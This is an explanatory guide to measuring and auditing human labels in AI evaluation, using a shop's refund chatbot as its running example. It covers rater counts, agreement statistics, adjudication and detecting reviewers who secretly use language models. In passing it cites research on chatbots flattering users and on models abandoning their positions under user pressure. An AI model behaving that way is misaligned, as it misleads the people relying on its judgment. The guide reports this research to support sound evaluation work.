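Korn and Welty (2026), researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the right number of raters per item depends on the measure. They find that one, three or five are often insufficient and that teams often need more than ten. Adding items generally helps more than adding raters when measuring agreement with the majority label, but a team that wants to capture the range of opinion needs more raters.

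In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used five sets of real labels to model how people answer. They then simulated one model that answers exactly as people do and another that adds noise, and looked for the fewest labels that would reliably show the first to be better. When they scored the models against the majority label, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. When they compared the full spread of answers, the best number was between 40 and 240 raters per item, with no more than 1,000 labels in total.

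Those large numbers shouldn't be treated as a general rule. For one dataset, the best use of 1,000 labels was to have 120 raters label each of only about eight items. Eight were enough because the simulated model was slightly worse on every item. A real assistant may fail only on questions about damaged goods, or only in Spanish, and a sample of eight conversations could easily include none of those failures. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their results by collecting new labels.

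The preference for one rater may not always hold. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that resampled real labels, found that even for agreement with the majority, the best number of raters per item was 40 on a set of chatbot conversations and 100 on a set of offensive texts, though it was still one on a set of toxic comments. One likely reason for the difference is that in both studies K, the number of raters per item, is also the number of answers each simulated model gives per item, so raising it makes the models' majority answers more stable too. The refund assistant gives a customer one reply, so the shop wouldn't get that benefit.

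The shop should assign one reader to each conversation to estimate how often the assistant fails. If it wants to know how customers feel about the assistant's tone, it should ask many people about each of a moderate number of replies.

### What the variance formula leaves out

The formula does not account for mistakes that reviewers share. If both of the shop's reviewers overlook the same 40% of failures, a true rate of 5% will look like 3%, however many conversations they read.

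The formula also treats each label as if it came from a different person, but the same two people label everything. If one is strict, she is strict in all 60 of her conversations. To account for this, the formula needs another term, σ_r²/J, where J is the number of reviewers and σ_r² is the variance in their strictness. If the failure rates that individual reviewers record typically differ from the average by two points, the margin of error with two reviewers can't fall below about 2.8 points, however many conversations they read.

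Pandita and colleagues measured how much this matters by resampling labels in two ways. One method treated each item's raters as unrelated to those of other items, while the other kept track of who had rated what. On the toxic comments, where the same people had rated 20 comments at a time, keeping track raised the number of labels needed for a statistically significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The number doubled for several other measures. Similarly, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) says that with automated judges, errors specific to particular judges can be reduced only by adding judges, not by adding items.

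Pandita and colleagues recommend having more people respond to each item. The shop could instead add people without adding reviews. If six employees each read 20 conversations, the shop still covers 120, and the lowest possible margin falls from 2.8 points to 1.6. However, the shop would have to train six people, who may know the policy less well than the specialist.

Finally, single reviews can't show how large the reviewers' errors are. In the example above, the shop would see only the total variance of 0.0475, not how much of it came from the reviewers. To measure that, it needs a second reviewer for only some of the conversations. Each week it could assign one reviewer to each of 80 conversations and two reviewers to each of another 20, which keeps the total at 120 reviews. The margin of error would rise from 3.9 points to 4.3.

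If two reviewers are equally strict, half their disagreement rate is an estimate of σ_e². In the example, they would disagree about one conversation in 60, so the shop would typically wait three weeks for the first disagreement. To learn how much of the noise comes from one person's inconsistency, the shop would also need to have reviewers judge some items more than once, as Fleisig and colleagues suggest.

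### Choosing outputs for an expert

A team with little expert time may want to use it on outputs where an automated judge is unsure. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for that uncertainty: experts may disagree about the output, or the judge may not know what experts think. Another expert label helps in the second case but won't settle a real disagreement.

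Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had labeled whether one sentence follows from the other. He gave his method between zero and ten of those labels per pair and had it choose a tenth of the pairs for further labeling. Choosing the pairs where the judge had the most uncertainty from lack of information removed 83% more error than choosing those with the most total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well and requires no statistical model.

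The judge's stated confidence was not useful, because it averaged above 90 out of 100 even though the judge's predictions of how people would answer were far off. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, by contrast, people did better than the automated fact-checker on the sentences where it was least confident. A team should therefore test whether its judge's confidence predicts mistakes before using it to decide what experts read.

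*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower task of estimating how well a language model judge's scores agree with people's. The method draws 20 random sets of outputs and measures how well the judge agrees with other language models on each set. People then label the set where that agreement is closest to the agreement across all the outputs. Across 15 datasets, the average error of the estimate was 18.7% lower than with an ordinary random sample.

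Unell and colleagues get this improvement by giving up the guarantee that the estimate is right on average. Their method also depends on the other models being a reasonable guide to which sets are typical, and they may not be if they share mistakes that people don't make, as Kohli's nine judges did. With a sample as small as the shop's, a lower average error may be worth that risk for a quick check on a judge. For the failure rate it reports to management, the shop should keep selecting sets at random or with recorded probabilities.

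## What does agreement between reviewers show?

If the shop has two people review the same 20 conversations each week, it will have 100 double-reviewed conversations after five weeks. The simplest summary is percent agreement, the share of conversations to which both reviewers gave the same label. Some of that agreement would occur anyway. Two people who each passed 95% of conversations at random, without reading them, would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

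κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept her overall pass rate but assigned her labels at random.

### Two sets with 94% agreement

Suppose the 100 conversations are a random sample, and the returns specialist and her colleague label them like this:

| Random sample | Colleague passes | Colleague fails |
|---|---|---|
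| Specialist passes | 92 | 3 |
| Specialist fails | 3 | 2 |

Two reviewers judge the same 100 conversations. Each passes 95 and fails five, and they agree on 94. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37.

Now suppose the engineers put together a balanced set, in which about half the conversations are failures:

| Balanced set | Colleague passes | Colleague fails |
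|---|---|---|
| Specialist passes | 47 | 3 |
| Specialist fails | 3 | 47 |

The reviewers again agree on 94, but chance agreement is now only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so kappa is 0.44/0.5 = 0.88.

The same two reviewers could have produced both results, even though a widely used scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977 rates 0.37 as "fair" and 0.88 as "almost perfect". Suppose each reviewer labels 97% of failures and 97% of good conversations correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A sample with 2% real failures would then give almost exactly the counts for the random sample, and a set with 50% real failures would give those for the balanced set.

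The low kappa is still a useful warning that percent agreement doesn't give. Under these assumptions, about three of the five conversations that each reviewer fails in the random sample are actually good. But kappa doesn't show whether the reviewers are careless or failures are just rare, so it helps to look at the failures directly. In the random sample, both reviewers failed only two of the eight conversations that at least one of them failed. In the balanced set, both failed 47 out of 53.

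Kappa is also unstable when failures are rare. If one reviewer had changed one label in the random sample, kappa could have been as low as 0.19 or as high as 0.52. In the balanced set, changing one label could move it only to 0.86 or 0.90. Kappa also doesn't always reflect a difference in strictness. If the specialist had failed all six disputed conversations in the random sample and her colleague had passed them, kappa would be 0.38, almost the same as before. The team should therefore report all four counts along with any coefficient.

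Krippendorff's alpha is useful when several reviewers label different but overlapping sets of conversations, or when they use a rating scale. It is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle missing labels, and it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. If six employees share the reviewing and any two of them have only a few conversations in common, alpha combines all the overlaps in one calculation. For the two sets above it gives 0.37 and 0.88 as well, so it has the same trouble with rare failures.

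### Agreeing and being wrong

When two reviewers disagree on a question that has a correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they each label the same 100 conversations and disagree on six, at least six of their 200 labels, or 3%, are wrong. The error rate could be much higher, because both reviewers could be wrong about any of the 94 conversations they agree on.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which people seem to have made the same mistakes. To build a benchmark of harmful social behavior by chatbots, such as flattery, the researchers had language models rewrite some real users' messages. They showed seven people pairs of messages and asked which one a real person had written. When the rewrite had passed an automated check for naturalness, the seven chose correctly only 29% of the time.

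People identified the messages correctly 29% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the score suggests that something about the rewrites consistently seemed more human. The researchers conclude instead that people couldn't tell the two kinds of message apart. If each person has a 29% chance of being right about a pair, and they answer independently, a majority of the seven will be right only about 11% of the time. Each person answered ten of these questions, so a few odd pairs could account for much of the result.

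A reviewer that gives an answer the same label every time isn't necessarily accurate either. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small language models by having each score 300 answers three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other for 92.3%. Their scores correlated only weakly with the average score from nine people, at 0.275 and 0.340.

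The human reviewers agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two of them. This was probably largely because the answers came from a very weak model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. A few adequate answers are easy to spot among many poor ones. A team can therefore raise agreement by including more easy cases, without improving its reviewers.

### How far people agree on real tasks

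Recent results vary widely. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) studied whether models give up a position when a user attacks the basis for holding it, for example by arguing that stable values are an illusion. Two people judged whether a model had held its position, partly given in or fully given in. Huang and colleagues asked narrower questions, such as whether a chatbot had claimed to have human experiences, and gave reviewers a written rubric for each.

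*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes labels from 186 physicians who judged whether a chatbot's reply met a stated criterion. HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, such as documents and spreadsheets, without being told whether a person or a model had produced each one.

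| What people judged | Items with two or more labels | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gave in, partly or fully (Au and Noronha) | 30 | 70.0% | 0.395 |
| Whether a reply broke a specific rule (Huang and colleagues) | 90 | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| The same, in a second study | 180 | 86.7% | 0.73 |
| Whether a reply met a medical criterion (Borgohain and Mariathas) | 29,511 | 77.5% | About 0.36 (estimate) |
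| Which piece of work was better (Patwardhan and colleagues) | From a set of 220 tasks | 71% | Not reported |

The difference between 0.395 and 0.76 is weak evidence that specific rules help reviewers agree. With only 30 items, the lower kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.73, which overlaps with the higher one's range of 0.62 to 0.90. The two studies also used different people and material. Au and Noronha attribute the lower agreement to the unclear boundary around partly giving in, and their counts support this. Seven of the nine disagreements about whether the model had given in at all were between "held" and "partly".

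Narrow questions didn't guarantee agreement either. In the second study by Huang and colleagues, kappa was 0.90 for claims of human experiences but 0.47 for speech that imitates human hesitation or casualness. These figures are rough because there were only 20 replies for each rule.

The HealthBench kappa in the table is estimated from the published rates. The physicians judged that replies met the criterion 77% of the time, so chance agreement is about 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646, and observed agreement of 77.5% gives a kappa of about 0.36. The kappa in the shop's random sample is almost the same, although the reviewers there agreed 94% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote an agreement range of 55% to 75% from the original HealthBench paper. Their own figures for HealthBench's seven groups of criteria run from 70% to 81%, so the original range probably comes from a different calculation.

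Haste probably doesn't explain the disagreement in GDPval, because each comparison took over an hour on average. The professionals weighed style and appearance as well as correctness, and two competent people can weigh those differently. If every comparison had two equally likely outcomes, 71% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.42, but graders could also call a tie, so the actual kappa depends on how the researchers counted ties.

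*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites a 2019 survey that found kappas of 0.3 to 0.6 when people evaluated generated text on subjective qualities. Agreement can be low outside AI evaluation too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the American psychiatric manual in which clinicians diagnosing major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28 despite structured criteria. The shop therefore can't take a published figure as its target and should instead compare its reviewers with their own earlier results on a similar mix of conversations.

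### Finding out why reviewers disagree

Suppose a customer returns headphones that she took out of the box and tried once, and the assistant refunds her. The specialist fails the conversation and her colleague passes it. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **A slip:** The colleague misread the order date.
- **Missing evidence:** Only the specialist saw a note from the warehouse that the ear pads were worn.
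- **A vague rubric:** The policy says "unused", and the reviewers disagree about whether trying headphones once counts as use.
- **Different values:** The policy allows goodwill refunds, and the reviewers disagree about how generous the shop should be.

The shop can tell these apart with a short test:

1. Each reviewer labels the conversation again after a week or two, without seeing either of the earlier labels. If the labels now match, the likely cause was a slip.
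2. If they still differ, both reviewers look at the complete record and write down the facts they are relying on. If that brings them together, at least one of them had lacked evidence.
3. If it doesn't, each reviewer writes two answers, one on what the policy requires and one on what the shop ought to do. If they differ on what the policy requires, the rubric is vague. If they differ only on what the shop ought to do, their values differ.

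The evidence has to come before the wording, because a reviewer who never saw the warehouse note can't show how she would apply "unused" to worn headphones. The two written answers matter because people whose values differ can still agree when they follow a detailed rule. The detailed hate speech guidelines in Röttger and colleagues' experiment may have had this effect.

A reviewer may change a label because the case is borderline, not because she slipped. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time for atypia, a borderline category. If the specialist changes her mind about one order date, she probably slipped, but if she often changes her mind about the same kind of case, those cases are probably borderline, and a clearer rule would help more than greater care.

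In the HealthBench labels, differences in strictness between physicians seem to have caused little of the disagreement. Which physician gave a label explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, while the criterion explained another 15.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

Much of the remaining 81.8% must reflect real differences between replies, since some met the criteria and others did not, but Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as noise in the physicians' judgments. Estimating reviewer noise as half the disagreement rate, as before, gives about 62% of the total variance. That figure still includes slips, which nobody can separate out because no physician judged the same case twice.

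Missing information mattered more than medical uncertainty. In a separate process, physicians had agreed on tags for some of the conversations, and the disagreement rates were as follows:

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

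Physicians apparently found it no harder to agree about a reply when medicine had no clear answer. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The user had also never told the chatbot the missing context, so a better review screen couldn't have supplied it. For the shop, the closest equivalent is a customer who writes "I want my money back" without saying which order she means. The rubric can specify what the assistant should do then, such as ask before it looks anything up.

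### Calibration sessions

In a calibration session, reviewers compare labels they gave independently and work out how to apply the rubric consistently. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar suggest collecting the cases where labels differ, asking which part of the rubric caused each disagreement, and agreeing on a rule that would make similar cases clear. The team adds the rule, or a definition or example, to the rubric and relabels the affected cases. If the reviewers still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason.

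*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a similar procedure for groups of online workers. It selects items for discussion where uncertainty appears to come mainly from disagreement between workers rather than ambiguity in the item. Participants explain the criteria they used, then write a guideline for similar items. This makes good use of the time, because a rule about products that customers have tried settles every later conversation of that kind as well as the one about the headphones.

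The shop could start with 20 conversations, which both reviewers would read for 80 minutes and then discuss for half an hour. At the usual 5% failure rate, a random 20 would contain only about one failure, so the engineers should add known failures and borderline cases. The specialist's colleague could explain her labels first, so she doesn't just defer to the specialist.

The reviewers must then label new conversations independently. Agreement on the cases they just discussed will be close to 100%, but this shows only that they remember the discussion. If agreement on new conversations doesn't improve, the rule may still be vague, or it may not have been the problem.

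### Settling what remains

How the shop settles disagreements between reviewers, a step called adjudication, can change its results. In the random sample, the failure rate is 2% if a conversation fails only when both reviewers fail it, and 8% if one fail is enough. In the balanced set, the same choice moves the rate only from 47% to 53%. The team should therefore choose its method before it sees the labels.

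| Method | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The minority view, even when it is right |
| Discussion | The independence of the labels; the more senior or confident person may prevail |
| Final decision-maker | A check on that person's own mistakes |
| Weighting reviewers by estimated accuracy | Simplicity, and sometimes a correct minority |
| Keeping every label | A single answer |

A majority vote takes little extra work once three people have labeled a conversation, but it can't settle a tie between two. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians, so nearly every disagreement was a tie. Discussion works with two people and can uncover a missed fact, but it takes time from both. Having one person make the final decision is quicker, but that person should decide before learning who gave which label, and should also read a few conversations on which the reviewers agreed.

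In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight reviewers by estimating how accurate each one is without knowing the correct labels. Their method can start from the majority labels and use them to estimate how often each reviewer catches failures and how often she passes good conversations. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each conversation is a failure, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

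Suppose the method estimates that 5% of conversations are failures, that the specialist catches 90% of failures and correctly passes 98% of good conversations, and that each of two colleagues catches 60% and correctly passes 90%. The specialist passes a conversation and both colleagues fail it. The odds that it is a failure are

(0.05/0.95) × (0.10/0.98) × (0.60/0.10)² = 0.19

which corresponds to a probability of 16%. A majority vote would have recorded a fail, while the weighted method would record a pass.

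The standard method assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If the two colleagues misread the policy in the same way, the method may treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and lower the specialist's weight, even though she is right. The method also can't work with only the shop's two reviewers. It has to estimate five numbers, which are the failure rate and two accuracy rates for each reviewer. Their pass-or-fail labels provide only three independent numbers, because the four shares in the table must add up to 100%. Three reviewers provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough in principle, though reliable estimates take many conversations.

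Keeping every label preserves the most information, and the team can still calculate a majority or weighted label later. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that benchmarks report results separately for cases where experts agreed and cases where they disagreed, so that readers can distinguish a model's clear mistakes from answers that some experts would accept. But the assistant needs one rule for refunding headphones, so the shop should store the original labels beside the policy owner's decision.

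## How are reviewers audited?

In an audit, the shop checks a small share of a reviewer's work against other evidence to estimate how often she is wrong. Adjudication can't provide this estimate because it only settles the labels of disputed conversations, and most conversations are read only once. An audit is similar to a qualification test, but it continues for as long as she reviews.

### Six ways to check a reviewer

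| Instrument | What the shop does | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control item | Places a conversation with an established label, unannounced, among the others | Carelessness and misread rules | Mistakes she shares with whoever set the label |
| Seeded failure | Alters a good conversation so that it contains a known failure | Overlooked failures, including rare kinds | Kinds of failure nobody thought to plant |
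| Repeated item | Shows her the same conversation again after some weeks | Slips and changing standards | Mistakes she makes every time |
| Blind second review | Gives a random share of her conversations to someone who can't see her labels | Mistakes on the ordinary mix of conversations | Mistakes both people make |
| Time per item | Logs how long she takes and what she opens | Labels given without reading | Slow but inattentive reading |
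| Written reason | Compares her notes with the order record and the policy | Correct labels based on wrong facts | Reasons she found after choosing the label |

To seed a failure, an engineer could copy a conversation in which the assistant correctly refunded $40 and change the payment record in the copy to $60. The reviewer should see both versions, some weeks apart. If she marks both as failures, she probably didn't notice the planted error. The engineers must leave both versions out when they calculate the assistant's failure rate.

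Time logs are easy to collect but also easy to misread. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute and labels a 1,000-word conversation after 40 seconds has read about a sixth of it. That may be enough if she only has to check whether the assistant confirmed the customer's identity at the start. A long time is weak evidence of careful reading, because she may have left the page open while doing something else. A record of what she opened is more useful, since it shows, for example, whether she opened the customer's photograph before deciding that a kettle had been dropped.

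Written reasons can reveal a mistake before it affects a label. Suppose a reviewer correctly fails a late refund but writes that the customer asked on day 34, when the record shows day 43. The same kind of misreading could produce a wrong label next time.

### The share of failures caught

Overall accuracy is as misleading in an audit as in a qualification test. If the engineers improve the assistant until only 2% of conversations fail, a reviewer who passes everything unread is right 98% of the time. The audit must therefore measure the share of real failures each reviewer catches separately from the share of good conversations she correctly passes. Random second reviews are slow to measure the first because failures are scarce. With 20 double-reviewed conversations a week, the shop would need about 50 weeks to collect 20 failures. If each reviewer instead received five control items a week,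 three of them failures, she would see 21 failures in seven weeks. The control items would take 20 minutes of her four hours each week.

The second reviews still allow a rough estimate of what both reviewers missed. Suppose that after 50 weeks, with all disputed labels settled, the specialist has found 15 real failures and her colleague 12, including nine that both found. The colleague caught nine of the specialist's 15, or 60%, and the specialist caught nine of the colleague's 12, or 75%. If they miss failures independently, the total is about

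15 × 12 / 9 = 20

The two reviewers found 18 different failures between them, so there are probably about two more that neither found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If the reviewers tend to overlook the same failures, which is likely, the true total is higher and each reviewer found a smaller share of it than the estimate suggests.

### What 20 control items can show

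A reviewer who labels 18 of 20 control items correctly scores 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The share of failures caught is even less certain, because it depends on fewer items. If 12 of the 20 were failures and she caught 11, the interval for that share is about 65% to 99%.

These intervals are too wide to use for ranking or dismissing reviewers. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and another 80%, the weaker one will score at least as well on 20 items about a quarter of the time. If ten reviewers were each right 90% of the time, there would be a 36% chance that at least one got 15 or fewer out of 20.

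Twenty items are enough to identify a reviewer who passes everything, because she would miss all 12 failures among them. A moderately low score is only a reason to read more of her work and talk to her about it. If she gets 90 out of 100 right, the confidence interval for her accuracy narrows to between 83% and 94%, but 100 items take 20 weeks at five a week, and her standards may have changed by then.

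### When the control item is at fault

Control items can have wrong or disputed labels. If two of 20 labels are wrong, a reviewer who judges every item correctly scores 90%, while one who makes the same two mistakes as the person who wrote the key scores 100%. As with qualification tests, auditors should use only items that two people independently labeled the same way.

Reviewers may also recognize control conversations. A control might carry last year's date, or show a refund of $60 beside a confirmation email for $40. A reviewer who notices this can read the controls carefully and skim the rest. Auditors can test for this by asking reviewers, after a batch, to guess which conversations were controls, and the guesses should be no better than chance.

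Finally, reviewers may share answers without meaning to cheat. If the shop's two reviewers discuss a strange case over lunch, the one who hasn't seen it yet will know the answer when it comes up. Giving them different control items in the same week reduces the problem, as does retiring items after a few uses. If reviewers score much better on old items than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old answers have probably spread.

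### Reviewers who secretly use language models

A reviewer who gets her labels from a chatbot passes off a model's judgment as a person's. A team that tests an automated judge against those labels is comparing one model with another. The reviewer may also be pasting customers' details into an outside service.

The first measurements of how often workers use language models covered writing tasks. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A classifier trained for this task labeled 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries as model-written, depending on the confidence threshold. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, detected only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT.

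*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up the next month, estimated the rate of model use on Prolific at about a third. In a second round with 720 workers, the researchers asked some of them not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image, which was harder to copy. The estimate fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. Disabling copy and paste had about the same effect, but it also removed a useful sign of model use. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable. Of 31 whose work was implausibly fast or contained pasted remnants of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

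Summarizing is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so those rates don't carry over to other tasks. Later estimates also depended on the method. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a survey of around 800 Prolific participants in which about a third said they had used a model for open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a case in which 45% of participants behaved in ways that suggested possible model use.

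The best evidence on AI-assisted submissions comes from workers' chat histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly. The researchers counted a submission as assisted if ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer, whether or not the study allowed it.

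| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers who had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once | 68.4% |
| Submissions with assistance | 1.0% |
| Share of assisted submissions from the top 5% of workers | 64.1% |
| Assisted submissions that included choices, ratings or exact answers | 52.6% |
| Assisted submissions approved for payment | 99.6% |

The rate did not detectably increase over more than three years. The published figures imply that even the heaviest users, the top 5% (21 people), had help on only about one submission in 18. But a team with six reviewers can't rely on an average of 1%, because one heavy user could supply a sixth of its labels.

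Sehgal and colleagues couldn't see workers' use of other chatbots, which most of them also used, so the 1% figure may be too low. But they studied only weekly ChatGPT users, which may have raised it. The submissions also came from many kinds of research studies. None of this evidence covers a company's own employees.

The approval rate suggests that the researchers who ran those studies seldom noticed or acted on assistance. Of the submissions they had ruled on, they approved all 60 in which the chat showed that the study prohibited AI. Speed may also be a poor clue. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who said they had observed model use, 28 relied on unusually fast completion as a sign, and just as many on an AI-like writing style. But in the Prolific records,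 assistance was more common in submissions that took longer. That may be because long tasks invite it, but anyone who looked only for fast work would miss these cases.

Text detectors don't help when the answer is a click on "pass" or "fail", and Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* advises researchers to ask questions about specific, recent experiences, which models answer poorly. That advice doesn't help when reviewers are judging a refund conversation, because a model can read the trace too.

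Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a method for labels alone. The team has a language model label the same items, then looks separately at the items to which the model gave each label. Within each group, it calculates

score = agreement with a colleague on the same item − agreement with her on different items

and averages the results. Take the conversations that the model passed. Suppose two honest reviewers each fail 5% of them, and both fail the same 3%. They agree on 96% of these conversations. If one reviewer's label for one conversation is compared with her colleague's label for another, they match 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The score is 0.055. A reviewer who copies the model passes all of these conversations, so she matches her honest colleague 95% of the time in both comparisons and scores zero.

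The researchers tested the method on four sets of real labels after replacing some workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen genuine worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. The AUC averaged between 0.85 and 0.94, but some of the workers treated as genuine scored below the average cheater. The method works less well if the cheater uses a different model from the team's, and it needs many labels from each person.

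Even a good detector flags many honest people when cheating is rare. A detector with an AUC of about 0.93 might catch 80% of cheaters and wrongly flag 10% of honest reviewers. In a pool of 100 people with five cheaters, it would flag four cheaters and nine or ten honest people. Yet of the 44 researchers who had observed model use, 39% rejected submissions and 39% blocked workers. Velutharambath and colleagues warn against penalizing workers based on such unreliable signals.

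The shop would do better to tell its reviewers what they may use a model for, since asking a model to translate a customer's message is different from asking it for the label. If the shop suspects a reviewer of getting labels from a model, it can ask her to explain several recent ones with only the trace in front of her.

### Honest minority judgments

Audits can also penalize honest disagreement. Suppose a control item contains a curt reply that most reviewers consider polite enough, but one reviewer fails it because customers from her background would find it rude. If the shop keeps only the people who score well on such items, it will end up with reviewers who share the majority's taste, and it may take their increased agreement as a sign of quality. The method of Zhang and colleagues has a similar weakness because it rewards people for agreeing with their peers. A sincere reviewer with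 unusual views can score as low as a cheater.

The shop can avoid much of this by restricting control items to settled cases, where a record or a written rule determines the answer. It can fairly test reviewers on whether the assistant refunded $40 or $60, but not on whether its apology sounded warm. But settled cases tend to be easy. A good score on them shows that a reviewer reads carefully and knows the rules, but it is little evidence of how well she would judge a cracked kettle. For such cases the shop has to rely on second reviews and written reasons, and treat a disagreement as a question to discuss.

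Reviewers should also be able to appeal. After each round, the shop could show a reviewer the control items she got wrong, with the reference label and the evidence for it, and let her contest the labels in writing. Someone who didn't set the label should decide the appeal without knowing who made it. If the appeal succeeds, the shop corrects the label and rescores everyone who saw the item. The shop can't use an item on a reviewer again once she has seen the answer, but appeals also help it find errors in the answer key. If reviewers contest five labels and win four of the appeals, the shop should recheck the remaining items before it scores anyone else.

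Appeals won't catch every control item that has a wrong answer. A crowd worker paid a few cents per label has little reason to spend ten minutes contesting one, and an employee may not want to challenge her manager. The organization running the review should therefore re-examine any control item that several good reviewers get wrong, even if nobody appeals.

### Drift over time

A reviewer's standards can change within a single task. In one study in Beck's dissertation, people became slightly less likely to label a statement as hateful or offensive as they labeled more statements.

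Over several months, drift is harder to recognize because the assistant changes too. If the recorded failure rate falls from 5% to 3%, the assistant may have improved or the reviewers may have become more lenient. If both reviewers have become similarly lenient, comparing their labels won't reveal it. The shop can find out by mixing old conversations with new ones and having reviewers relabel the old ones without seeing the original labels.

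Suppose the specialist relabels 40 old conversations over eight weeks and changes six labels. If she changes three from fail to pass and three from pass to fail, she is inconsistent on close cases, but there is no sign that her standard has moved. If she changes all six in the same direction, chance is an unlikely explanation, with a probability of only

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03

The old conversations a reviewer regrades should include many that she failed the first time, because leniency shows mainly when she passes conversations she once failed. Her old and new grades are comparable only if the rubric hasn't changed in between.

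### Auditing the lead reviewer

Control items are of little use for auditing the returns specialist if she set their labels herself. The same problem arises in research. In their study of how papers report human evaluation, Mei and colleagues had a lead author check a random 60% (105) of the papers that other people had coded. Even a check that large can't reveal mistakes in the lead authors' own understanding of the questions.

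The manager who owns the returns policy could audit the specialist by labeling 15 conversations a month, which takes an hour. She should work from the order record and the policy, without seeing the specialist's labels. Even if the two agree on all 15, the specialist's error rate could still be as high as 18%, so the manager should use some of the hour on cases likely to reveal a misunderstanding. For example, refunds requested between days 28 and 40 would probably show whether the specialist counts the 30 days from the wrong date.

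The shop can also compare the specialist's labels with later events. If customers win disputes with their banks over refusals she marked as correct, someone should reread those conversations. A lost dispute doesn't prove she was wrong, because the bank may have applied a different standard from the shop's.

### Records that let an outsider repeat the audit

An outsider can't check an audit if the shop keeps only the final scores. Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, provide a standard form for recording how people evaluated a system's outputs. HEDS stands for Human Evaluation Datasheet, and the form covers the following points, among others:

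- how many outputs the reviewers labeled, and how the team selected them
- whether reviewers were experts, were paid, knew the researchers or were researchers themselves
- what training they received and what they saw on the screen
- what quality checks the team used, such as known good or bad outputs
- whether the team excluded reviewers or individual labels that failed those checks
- how far reviewers agreed with one another and, in a new pair of questions, with themselves

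Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the evaluation begins. This matters most for exclusions, because a team that decides afterwards which reviewers were unreliable can, even unintentionally, remove those whose labels it dislikes. The total number of reviewers on the form leaves out those who were excluded, so a team should state separately how many it removed and why.

The people who ran the evaluation fill in the form themselves. Mei and colleagues point out that nobody outside the team validates such checklists and that peer reviewers rarely audit them. The form also describes the procedure but doesn't include the labels. For an outsider to repeat the audit, the shop would need to keep every original label with the reviewer's code and written reason, the time and the rubric version. It should also keep the control items with their evidence, each appeal and its outcome,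 and the random numbers it used to select conversations for second review. Once the shop had removed customers' personal details, an outside auditor could recalculate each reviewer's scores, relabel a fresh random sample and compare the results with the shop's figures.

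## How are human labels used to test automated judges?

Engineers can audit an automated judge much as they audit a reviewer. They compare its labels with reference labels and measure the share of failures it catches and the share of good outputs it passes. They can also use these two shares to correct the judge's reported failure rate.

### Building, tuning and testing

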